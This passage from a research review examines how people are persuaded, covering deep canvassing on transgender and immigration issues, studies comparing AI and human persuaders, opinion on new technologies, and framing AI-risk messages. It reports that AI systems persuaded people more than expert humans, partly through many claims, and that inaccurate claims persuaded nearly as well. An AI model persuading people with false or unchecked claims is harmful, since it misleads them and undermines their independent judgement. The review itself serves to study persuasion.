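*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports the results of deep canvassing in Miami. Deep canvassing means longer conversations, on the doorstep or by telephone, in which both sides exchange personal stories without judgement. Activists tried it because they feared a backlash after the county commission passed an ordinance in December 2014 protecting transgender people from discrimination.

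The 56 canvassers told voters that they might have to vote on repealing the ordinance, asked what they thought of it, and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked each voter about a time when others had judged them for being different, and suggested that transgender people might feel much the same. At the end they asked whether and how the conversation had changed the voter's mind. Each conversation took about ten minutes. Voters in the control group had a placebo conversation about recycling.

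Of the 1,825 people in the study, 501 came to the door. Of those, 429 answered a survey that began three days later and 385, or 77%, answered one that began three months later. Both surveys contained dozens of unrelated questions, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone had connected the surveys with the visit.

The conversation made people about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on the feeling thermometer. By comparison, Americans' average feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treated group was still more accepting in every survey up to three months, and transgender and non-transgender canvassers were equally successful. The 10-point change is an average, and Kalla told Peoria Public Radio (2016) that people's reactions varied.

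The effect on policy attitudes was smaller and appeared later. Three days and three weeks after the conversation, the treated group supported the anti-discrimination law no more than the control group did. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they defined the word in the question from the six-week survey onwards. Support was then 0.36 higher in the treated group than in the control group on a scale from −3 to +3, or 6 points on a 0–100 scale. After three months the difference was 0.30, or 5 points.

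The researchers registered their reason for changing the question before they ran the six-week survey, which makes the finding more credible than if they had explained the change afterwards. The three-month result is still borderline, because it is significant only under a one-sided test and would fall just outside the conventional limit under the usual two-sided test. The early surveys are a warning for anyone talking to people about AI, because a listener's feelings can change without affecting her answer about a law if she does not see what the law has to do with those feelings.

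*Gay persuasion update* (2016), a blog post about the Miami study, predicts a weaker effect in a live campaign, where voters hear from both sides. Broockman and Kalla had tested part of this by showing everyone in the six-week survey one attack advertisement from a similar campaign elsewhere, which is much milder than months of organised opposition. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the gap between them did not shrink, and the advertisement's effect had worn off by three months.

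### Three larger experiments

In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) repeated the work on a larger scale, with 230 canvassers who reached 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. None of the organisations involved had done deep canvassing before.

The first experiment concerned unauthorised immigrants. It took place in Tennessee and California in the months before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. The researchers invited 217,600 registered voters and assigned the 7,870 who took part to three groups. In the full conversation, canvassers asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, talked about immigrants they knew, corrected common misconceptions and argued for more generous policies. The short version left out only the stories. The third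 group had a placebo conversation.

The second experiment, in four other cities, was again about transgender people. Some voters watched a video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet. Others watched it and also exchanged stories with the canvasser. In the third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories by telephone with people in those cities whom nobody had reached at home.

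| Conversation | Average length | Effect on policy attitudes | Effect on prejudice | Last survey | Share of those reached who answered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.09 | 0.07 | about 4.5 months | 58% |
| Immigration, arguments only | 5 minutes | not detectable | not detectable | about 4.5 months | 58% |
| Transgender people, video and personal stories | 10.5 minutes | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1 month | 53% |
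| Transgender people, video only | 7.7 minutes | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1 month | 53% |
| Transgender people, stories by telephone | 6.6 minutes | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 month | 72% |

The effects are in standard deviations, averaged over all the follow-up surveys, and a positive number means more support for inclusive policies or less prejudice. The shares in the last column cover everyone in each experiment, including the placebo group. All the effects are small. An effect of 0.08 would equal 2 points on a 0–100 scale if the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. The overall effect was about half as large in the first two experiments as in Miami, and about a quarter as large by telephone.

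These are intent-to-treat effects among people who came to the door or the telephone and gave their name, including those who then refused to talk. They exclude everyone who was out. In the immigration experiment, canvassers reached 30% of the participants, so the average effect across everyone on the list was nearer 0.02 standard deviations than 0.08. The list itself included only people who had agreed to take surveys.

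The change in policy attitudes lasted for months. The effect of the full conversation about immigration was 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months, and these differences could be due to chance. The effect on prejudice went from 0.07 to 0.05, and the last figure was not quite statistically significant. About four in ten of the people canvassers reached did not answer the final survey, but Kalla and Broockman found no sign that the treated and control groups dropped out at different rates.

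Some of the change was existing supporters becoming firmer. On average, people strongly supported 33% of the listed immigration policies, up from 29%. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. The second figure matters more to a campaign that needs new supporters.

Deep canvassing sometimes has less lasting effects. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), conversations about reducing the number of people in jail increased support for that policy a week later, whether or not the canvassers talked about racism. The effects were weaker after people saw an opposing message, and after six months.

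### Stories, arguments and listening

Deep canvassing conversations have many parts, so a successful one does not show which part persuaded people. The immigration experiment came closest to isolating one. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, and adding stories to them made the effect significantly larger. Kalla and Broockman argue that people treat an argument as an attempt to manipulate them and look for objections, but find a story harder to object to. People also find it easier to admit they were wrong to someone who does not judge them.

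The full conversation was also more than twice as long as the one without stories, and the extra time may have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that length made no detectable difference in the second experiment, where watching the video worked about as well as watching it and also exchanging stories. That experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference, but it casts doubt on the popular idea that voters need to tell a story of their own before they can be persuaded.

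Many canvassers and researchers would give the credit to listening. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro and colleagues, 2025) tested listening separately from storytelling. Professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes on unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised careful, non-judgemental listening.

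The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Participants thought better of canvassers who listened well, and good listening made them process the conversation more, but it did not make the story any more persuasive.

Santoro and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test of listening than the doorstep experiments, because it varied listening while keeping the story. But the participants had already agreed to a conversation. On a doorstep or at a family dinner, listening well may matter because it keeps the other person from ending the conversation before the story begins. Participants also liked the listeners more, which could matter to someone who hopes to raise the subject again, even if listening doesn't make the first conversation more persuasive.

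### How persuasive people are in writing

All these canvassers followed a script, usually on a subject where feelings about a group of people matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best baseline for ordinary arguments about policy. The study tested whether AI systems could persuade better than skilled people, so it also measured how persuasive the people were.

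Participants in Britain rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The partner was a person or an AI system, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The effects below are differences from that control group.

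| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 132 | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Lay people selected in a tournament | 87 | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 further hours | 9.7 |

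The selected lay people were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 who had competed over three weeks. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. All the groups except the ordinary lay people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Choosing the best people and giving them these advantages only about doubled the effect. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, did no better than the selected lay people. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, so who makes the case matters less than one might think, at least in written conversations between strangers.

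The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters gained 1.0 point over their earlier results, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the benefit of coaching is uncertain. The effect of AI systems was about 13 or 14 points, depending on which experiments one combines.

Some of these changes crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 24% to 34% supported it after talking to a person, depending on the group, and 48% supported it after talking to an AI system.

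### Why the machines did better

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the amount of information. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an AI system produced 294 words in under a second. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across groups of persuaders, the number of such claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

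That could be a coincidence, since AI systems differ from people in many ways. To test the explanation, the researchers made some of the AI systems reply as slowly and briefly as a debater. These systems made fewer claims, about 12 per conversation, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. Participants also rated them lower, and the drop was larger for the strength of their arguments and how much they taught than for whether they made people feel understood.

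The test is strong evidence that speed and length affect persuasion, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is what matters. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new total of between four and five. The slowed AI systems made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. Something other than the number of claims must have helped the debaters, perhaps a better choice of claims.

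The claims also did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were wrong.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested how much an AI system's persuasiveness depends on evidence. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it with the system. In the standard version, the system answered each person's reasons with evidence, and average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale, from 80.5 to 69.6. When the researchers told the system to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used far more stories, metaphors and examples and made more appeals to empathy, but belief fell by only 3.8 points.

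None of the other changes they tried made a detectable difference. Belief fell by 11.6 points when they told the system to inform people rather than persuade them, by 9.1 when they warned participants that it would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when they presented the exchange as a debate. These comparisons could have missed moderate differences, since each had a good chance of detecting only a gap of 6 points or more. In a second experiment, a single tailored message produced most of the effect of a full conversation, reducing belief by 11.8 points compared with 14.6. A conversation on an unrelated subject reduced it by 1.4.

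When the researchers asked for short replies, the system wrote half as many words and belief fell by 13.8 points, no less than usual. The short replies still contained about two-thirds as many claims as the long ones, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had cut the number of claims to a third, which may explain why their result for slowed AI systems was different. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence. Few people can do that from memory on whatever subject a stranger brings up.

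### How both can be right

Canvassers had no measurable effect on views about immigration when they used arguments without stories, and an AI system had very little effect on belief in conspiracy theories when it used stories without evidence. These results are compatible because the listeners were deciding different things. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence can contradict it directly. Views on whether to give unauthorised immigrants legal status depend partly on facts, but also on how much sympathy a person has for the immigrants.

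Persuasion also depends on what the listener has heard before. By the autumn of 2018, almost all Americans must have heard the usual arguments about immigration, so five more minutes of them added little. Kalla and Broockman give the same reason for the failure of campaign contact late in a general election. The AI systems in the British study could usually tell people something new, and their advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

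The distinction between stories and facts is not sharp. The woman in the restaurant was telling a story, but a viewer who had never thought about toilets as a problem for transgender people also learned something from it. In the British study, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or questions than on facts in 71% of the conversations that people led, and those conversations were about as persuasive as the rest. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this does not show that the two methods work equally well for everyone, but it suggests that neither is required.

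If the listener has never heard what a proposed law would do or why some researchers are worried, a conversation about AI risk resembles the British study more than the immigration experiment, and explaining these things should achieve more than repeating a familiar argument. If she already knows the arguments and finds the people who make them alarmist or self-important, more facts may have as little effect as they did in the doorstep conversations. Speakers also can't tell a personal story about living through human extinction. They can tell a true story about a fraud or a lost job, but it is evidence about a different harm.

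### From paid chats to real conversations

The 4.7 points that ordinary people achieved in the British study are probably too high an estimate of what anyone can achieve with a message to a stranger. Participants were paid to take part, the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check, and nobody argued for the other side. A stranger who receives an unexpected message about AI policy can ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to obtain outside a paid survey.

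Participants also gave their second rating straight after the conversation. The researchers surveyed 2,782 of them again in September 2026, five to ten months later. Among these people, the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4 (confidence interval −1.1 to 1.9), and the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months cannot come only from participants saying what researchers want to hear. This argument applies to the AI systems but not to the human persuaders, whose immediate effect may include some politeness.

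This seems to conflict with the finding that deep canvassing still had an effect after four and a half months. But the canvassing effect was only ever about 0.08 standard deviations, or 2 points if the standard deviation is 25, which is barely outside the range still possible for the human persuaders in the British study. The text chats may have produced a large temporary change on top of a small lasting one, and the canvassing surveys, which began days after the visit, may have missed most of the temporary part. Different issues and methods could also explain the apparent conflict, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of conversation directly.

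People might be more persuasive face to face, where a listener can see that the speaker is sincere, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive. They also note that their persuaders were writing to strangers. Much real-world persuasion happens between people who already know and trust each other, and an AI system's advantage over a stranger may not extend to a friend.

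## Public opinion on unfamiliar technologies, and on AI risk

Canvassers mostly raise subjects that voters have heard argued about for years. People rarely have a settled view of a technology they first heard of last month, so they should be easier to persuade about it. The third premise of the case for talking to people about AI relies on this. But if people can form an opinion in one conversation, they may lose it just as easily in another, and the first speaker will have gained little.

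The political scientist Philip Converse noticed in the 1960s that when interviewers asked the same people the same policy question every two years, many of the answers changed for no visible reason. He concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on these questions and answered only because someone had asked. The same may be true of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a survey in which about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

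### What happens after the first message

The political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied how people form a first opinion of a technology and how they respond to facts they learn later. In November 2008 they surveyed voters leaving polling stations in Illinois about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that might make energy cheaper but might also harm people's health. They randomly varied whether voters read arguments for or against the technology, and whether an argument came with a supporting scientific finding. In a follow-up survey days later, some of the same voters read further information that was favourable, unfavourable or neutral.

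The arguments changed opinions, but adding a scientific finding to them increased their effect only slightly, and facts had no more effect than background factors such as people's values. By the follow-up, people who had formed a clear opinion no longer read new facts impartially. People who had come to favour carbon nanotubes found favourable facts more convincing than unfavourable ones and tended to take neutral facts as further support. Psychologists call this directional motivated reasoning: judging information by whether it supports what one already thinks.

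If people treat new technologies this way, their opinions are easy to create but harder to reverse, so whoever reaches a listener first has an advantage, whether or not they are right.

Voters at a few polling stations in Illinois do not represent the country as a whole, though, and only some of them answered the follow-up. People can also call a fact unconvincing and still move a little towards the position it supports.

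Druckman himself later questioned how much of this behaviour reflects motivated reasoning. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that much of the evidence fits another explanation equally well, in which people want to be accurate but disagree about which sources to trust. If a listener is protecting her opinion, better evidence will not help much, but if she distrusts the source, the same evidence may persuade her when it comes from someone else.

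An earlier pair of experiments, reported by Dennis Chong and Druckman in 2010, also suggests that first messages often have less influence than later ones. Participants read opposing messages about an American surveillance law or a plan to manage urban growth. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The exceptions were people who had thought deliberately about what they read, formed an opinion at the time, and later stuck to it.

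When a message changes someone's weakly held view on a technology, the new view can therefore be easy to reverse or surprisingly stubborn, depending on how much the person thought about the message. A colleague who politely agrees with a talk about AI risk without thinking it through will probably agree with the next speaker too. If she works out her own view after the talk, later speakers will find it harder to change her mind, even if they have a better case.

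The order of messages also matters when opponents are trying to persuade the same people. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) used survey experiments on nationally representative American samples to test ways to protect a scientific consensus against people who exaggerate its uncertainty. Warning people about the exaggeration in advance reduced its effect and made information about the consensus more persuasive. Correcting it afterwards also helped, but less, which they attribute to motivated reasoning.

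A speaker could copy this by telling a relative which objections she will hear and answering them in advance. The experiments support doing so where experts agree, but experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so the experiments don't support telling her to dismiss everyone who doubts it.

### Information that divides people

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, accepts that a little information can change people's views on a new technology, but he and his colleagues argue that it will not move everyone in the same direction. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested two predictions about how Americans' views would change as they learned about nanotechnology in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). The first was that they would come to like it, since most people who already knew about it did. The second was that they would divide according to their cultural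 outlook, meaning their general preferences about how society should work.

Kahan and colleagues measured outlook on two scales. The first runs from hierarchical people, who are comfortable with differences in rank, to egalitarians, who are not. The second runs from individualists, who want people and markets left alone, to communitarians, who put more weight on collective needs. In their theory, individualists are slow to believe that a technology is dangerous because that belief would justify restricting commerce, while egalitarians are open to the belief because they blame industry for inequality.

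In December 2006 they surveyed about 1,850 adults online. About 1,500 read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better medicines and cheaper energy, and one on its possible risks, such as harm to people who breathe in the particles. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater, and by how much. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers are more favourable to nanotechnology.

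| Cultural outlook | Definition only | With balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Hierarchical individualists who read the information were more favourable to nanotechnology than those who hadn't, and communitarians of both kinds were less favourable, though the overall average showed no apparent effect. Without the information, egalitarian communitarians liked nanotechnology slightly more than hierarchical individualists did, but with it they liked it 0.24 less.

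Kahan and colleagues describe this as strong confirmation that information polarises people, but the data don't support so strong a claim. A change of 0.16 on this scale is about 5 points on a 0–100 scale. With 350 readers divided among four outlooks, each group averaged fewer than 90 people, and the significance tests were one-sided, which makes them easier to pass. The split between hierarchical and egalitarian people was, on its own, significant only at the 10% level. Nearly all the division was between individualists and communitarians.

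Race and political ideology also divided readers. Black respondents averaged 2.02 if they read the information and 2.32 if they read only the definition, a larger gap than for any cultural outlook. Liberals and conservatives diverged significantly, but Republicans and Democrats did not. This suggests that reading two short paragraphs about a new technology does not necessarily make it a party issue.

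In the same survey, 81% of people familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, nuclear power, mad cow disease and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology would not explain. Other traits, probably including an individualistic outlook, made people both less worried in general and more curious about technology. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, the journal article on the experiment, also found no support for the idea that familiarity makes people view the technology more favorably. Similarly, even if the people who have read the most about AI risk are the most worried, the same reading might not worry everyone else.

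Who delivers the information can widen or narrow the divide. In another experiment that Kahan and Rejeski summarise, people read arguments about nanotechnology from fictional policy experts whose values they could guess. They tended to agree with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever side he took. When each side included experts with differing values, the views of people with different values moved closer together. A libertarian uncle may therefore listen more to an entrepreneur who worries about AI than to an activist who makes the same case. It would also help if he knew that people like him disagree about AI, since he would then have to consider the arguments.

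Finding a less divisive example of nanotechnology was harder. When the information emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk, and the pattern reversed when it emphasised monitoring pollution. An example meant to appeal to both sides, in which businesses sold nanotechnology to clean up the environment, did not unite them. Examples in which nanotechnology protected people from arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons made it seem more dangerous, apparently because readers' anxiety about the threat extended to the technology.

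AI could divide people in more than one way. An individualist may dislike rules that restrain AI companies but may also dislike the idea of a few companies running everyone's lives. Which of these she thinks of first probably depends on what the speaker talks about. The nanotechnology experiments suggest that speakers are poor at predicting the result.

Kahan and Rejeski thought nanotechnology was heading for the kind of cultural conflict seen over nuclear power and genetically modified food, though they did not think it inevitable. They also cautioned that their experiments used fictional experts under laboratory conditions. No conflict on that scale followed, perhaps because too few politicians and campaigners took an interest for most people to learn which side they were supposed to be on. AI gets far more attention than nanotechnology did, so the lack of conflict over nanotechnology is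 weak evidence that AI will avoid one.

### A Harvard audience hears the case for extinction risk

Members of the public rarely hear an hour-long discussion of extinction risk from AI. The audience at Harvard in March 2026 heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models, which learn from human writing, might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

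The average risk estimate rose by about 6 percentage points among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Kestin and Soares also asked them how much they had heard about the subject before that day.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
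| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The people who knew least changed their estimates the most, as the third premise predicts. Their 12-point rise came from nine of the fifteen people moving up by about one answer range each. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs, which could easily be chance.

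Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard the arguments before. An expert who has already considered a dozen arguments about AI has little reason to revise her estimate after hearing them again, whether that estimate was 5% or 95%.

Before the event, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates. Afterwards, less familiar people gave higher estimates than more familiar people. The event therefore had its greatest effect on the listeners least equipped to judge the argument. This is useful to know for someone who wants to persuade them, but it doesn't show that their estimates became more accurate.

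Confidence also rose, by 0.80 on a five-point scale among newcomers who had known a little, compared with 0.30 across the audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs, but an audience might report the same thing after an hour with a fluent speaker. Druckman and Bolsen's results suggest that these people would be harder to persuade back to their earlier views if their confidence lasted, but nobody surveyed them again.

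The pattern by familiarity has its own weakness, because people were asked about their prior familiarity only in the second survey, after the talk. People who were surprised by the talk may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, and people who were unimpressed may have remembered knowing a lot. Either effect would produce part of the pattern in the table even if everyone had arrived knowing the same amount.

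The speaker and the moderator, who had the greatest stake in the evening, also wrote the paper, chose the questions and interpreted the answers, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. There was also no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice.

The audience had chosen to come to an event for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. About 40% agreed when a student association surveyed 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience's rise from 93% to 96% is weak evidence of how those undergraduates would have reacted, and they are closer to the people a speaker usually needs to persuade. The share of the audience who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%, so part of the effect was to strengthen existing support.

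### Randomised tests of messages about AI

Experiments that randomly assign people to different messages provide the missing control group, but participants see the messages on a screen instead of hearing a live speaker. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments, showing 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

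This is good evidence against the fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from bias or misinformation. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about risk, not policy attitudes.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they read or watched media items about AI. Afterwards, more of them named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Asking people to list causes mostly measures what is on their minds, and someone who has just watched a film about AI will think of AI whether or not she is more worried than before.

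Two experiments on jobs measured policy attitudes, and their results differed. Menon and Zhang's forecasts of automation made readers more worried but did not change their support for any of the policies they were asked about. Battiston and colleagues showed people a pessimistic political statement, which increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene. One possible reason for the difference is that people learn from a forecast what will happen, but infer from a political statement that somebody could do something about it. Another is that intervention by politicians is a vaguer demand than a universal basic income, so respondents commit to less by agreeing to it.

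Neither experiment used the argument about extinction. Whether that argument increases support for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems must be inferred from tests of other messages and other outcomes.

Experiments with mock news articles show that general attitudes to AI can move in either direction. People who read about AI's benefits and people who read about its dangers report different levels of support for developing it. This fits the idea that people hold these views weakly, and it suggests that both campaigners and the companies that build AI could shift attitudes by publishing articles.

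A better test of the third premise would follow the same people for longer. Researchers could randomly assign them to hear the case for AI risk, wait a month, then randomly assign half of them to hear the case against it, and ask about the same specific law each time. If the second message erased the effect of the first, early persuasion would matter little in a contested debate. If people resisted the second message, campaigners on both sides would have a strong reason to persuade people early.

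### Whether to lead with extinction or with concrete harms

Campaigners disagree about which danger to mention first. One side thinks that extinction is too remote to make people act and that campaigns should start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs, chatbots that damage children or data centres that use up local water. The other side replies that extinction is the reason many campaigners care about AI and that people who join for other reasons may make different demands.

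The strongest evidence that concrete harms are better at motivating people to act than extinction risk comes from a randomised trial in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest and social movements. It measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about specific harms from AI. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, compared with around 3% in the study by Battiston and colleagues.

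The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably ranks the harms against one another. A score of 14 would then mean that extinction mobilised people much less than environmental damage did, not that only 14% were willing to act. The gap between the two petitions is also hard to interpret, because they differed in wording, in the countries involved, and in how long people had spent reading beforehand.

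*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, whose message test also put existential risk last, suggests three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't relate a story about extinction to their own lives, whereas most parents can picture a child confiding in a chatbot. These are plausible, but a ranking of messages cannot show which of them explain the result.

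The two tests' rankings are more similar at the bottom than at the top. Jobs and children did best in the American message test, but in the British one jobs did much worse than the environment. A campaigner who switched from extinction to jobs because of the American test could be choosing a message that was mediocre in the British one. News may also affect the ranking, since an AI scandal involving children can make child safety the most effective subject for a few weeks.

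Supporters of concrete messages also compare participation. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew around 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project was abandoned. But signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The residents were also opposing a building near their homes, and many of them might accept it somewhere else, which would do nothing about extinction risk.

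The main argument for mentioning extinction is that people's reasons for wanting action affect which action they want. Worry about water use leads naturally to planning rules, and worry about chatbots for teenagers leads to age limits. Neither requires anyone to test the most powerful systems before a company releases them. Coppock and Green found that changing one political attitude often leaves related ones unchanged, so concern about one harm may not spread to another by itself.

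People who favour starting small point to Britain's Online Safety Act. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen large amounts of harmful content on social media, helped build support for a law that now covers much more than the content she saw. People who first pay attention out of concern for children might later learn about other dangers. The example is encouraging, but it is only one case, and harmful content and platform design are much more closely related than water bills and extinction.

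A speaker who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly begin with jobs. But if she thinks the danger to jobs is exaggerated and mentions it only because it does well in message tests, she is concealing her real reason, and a relative who finds out may trust her less on everything else.

Someone talking to her brother about AI can raise more than one concern, whereas a poster has room for only one message. She can ask what bothers him about AI, take it seriously, and then explain why she thinks the most powerful systems could cause something worse. Because concern doesn't reliably spread from one subject to another, she needs to make the connection herself, for instance by pointing out that a company unable to control what its chatbot tells a teenager may also be unable to control a more capable system. The message tests did not include conversations, so it is unknown whether this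 works better than starting with extinction.

### What the polls can and cannot show

Some advocates of concrete messages also argue that the extinction message is failing to raise concern about the risk it describes. They cite the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, for the claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners talked about it more.

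A fall that large would be remarkable, but the two percentages establish it only if they come from the same question, put to similar people in the same countries. Wording alone can easily produce a gap of 31 points. Respondents who are asked separately about each of ten dangers can say yes to all of them, but those who are asked to choose their main worries from a list will leave some out. Seismic's own findings show how much depends on the question, since 70% of people wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, and someone could hold that view without listing loss of control among their worries.

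Other polling does not suggest that people have relaxed about AI in general. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Pew's question doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, so these results cannot directly refute the claim that concern about loss of control halved. Even if it did halve, the figures would not show that campaigns about extinction caused the drop.

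Support for AI regulation is high. A Gallup survey published in 2025 found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. In British polling, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and only 15% thought there was already enough regulation.

The American question is more informative because it mentions a cost. But "rules for AI safety" could mean many different things, and combining them with data security may attract people who care only about privacy. Respondents also did not hear an opponent argue that the rules would let China take the lead in AI or raise the price of software. Early opinions on technologies change easily, so support for a particular bill could be well below 80% once a campaign against it begins.

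If the polls are even roughly right, most people don't need to be persuaded to want rules. Of 100 people who resemble Gallup's respondents, about 80 already want them, so a speaker could convert at most about 20. Those who already want rules may still learn what a specific proposal would do, or come to care more about it.

There is more room for that last change, since AI did not rank among the twenty most important issues in the survey behind *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Representatives have little reason to act on AI rules if the voters who want them care more about twenty other issues. People seem to care much more about local data centres. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that they opposed data centres near their communities, and by then more than 800 local groups in 49 states were organising against them.

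## Relatives and friends

Few people will discuss AI risk with a canvasser or hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard, but many could hear about it from a relative or friend. Closeness should help in some ways. Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) note in *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* that friends and family are among the sources people trust most on climate change. Relatives and friends can also return to the subject later, whereas a canvasser gets about ten minutes.

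Closeness can also limit persuasion, because relatives often agree already and those who disagree may keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. Goldberg and colleagues observe that people seldom discuss climate change with friends and family, however much they trust them. But Baldassarri and de Jong (2025), in *Partisanship Meets Social Networks*, find that some people still discuss politics with close contacts who support another party. Those who do are less hostile to that party, although this may be because less hostile people find such conversations easier.

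### Why similarity does not prove influence

Suppose a survey finds that people who worry about AI mostly have friends who worry about it too. Their friends may have persuaded them, but people also choose friends who see the world as they do (homophily), and friends share surroundings. For example, two engineers in the same office may have read the same alarming report. Even when influence is real, one survey cannot show who influenced whom, because each friend may have influenced the other.

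Surveying the same people twice helps show whether relatives and friends persuade each other, but not enough to be sure. If a man was worried in January and his wife had become worried by June, he may have persuaded her. Or perhaps both follow the news, he more closely, and she would have reached the same view without him.

How much homophily biases estimates of influence depends partly on how political conversations start. *The Incidental Pundit* (Minozzi, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes two possibilities. People may seek out partners who are knowledgeable and already agree with them, or politics may come up by accident while they talk about something else. In the first case, people who discuss AI with each other mostly agreed beforehand, so comparing them with people who never discuss it reveals very little about influence.

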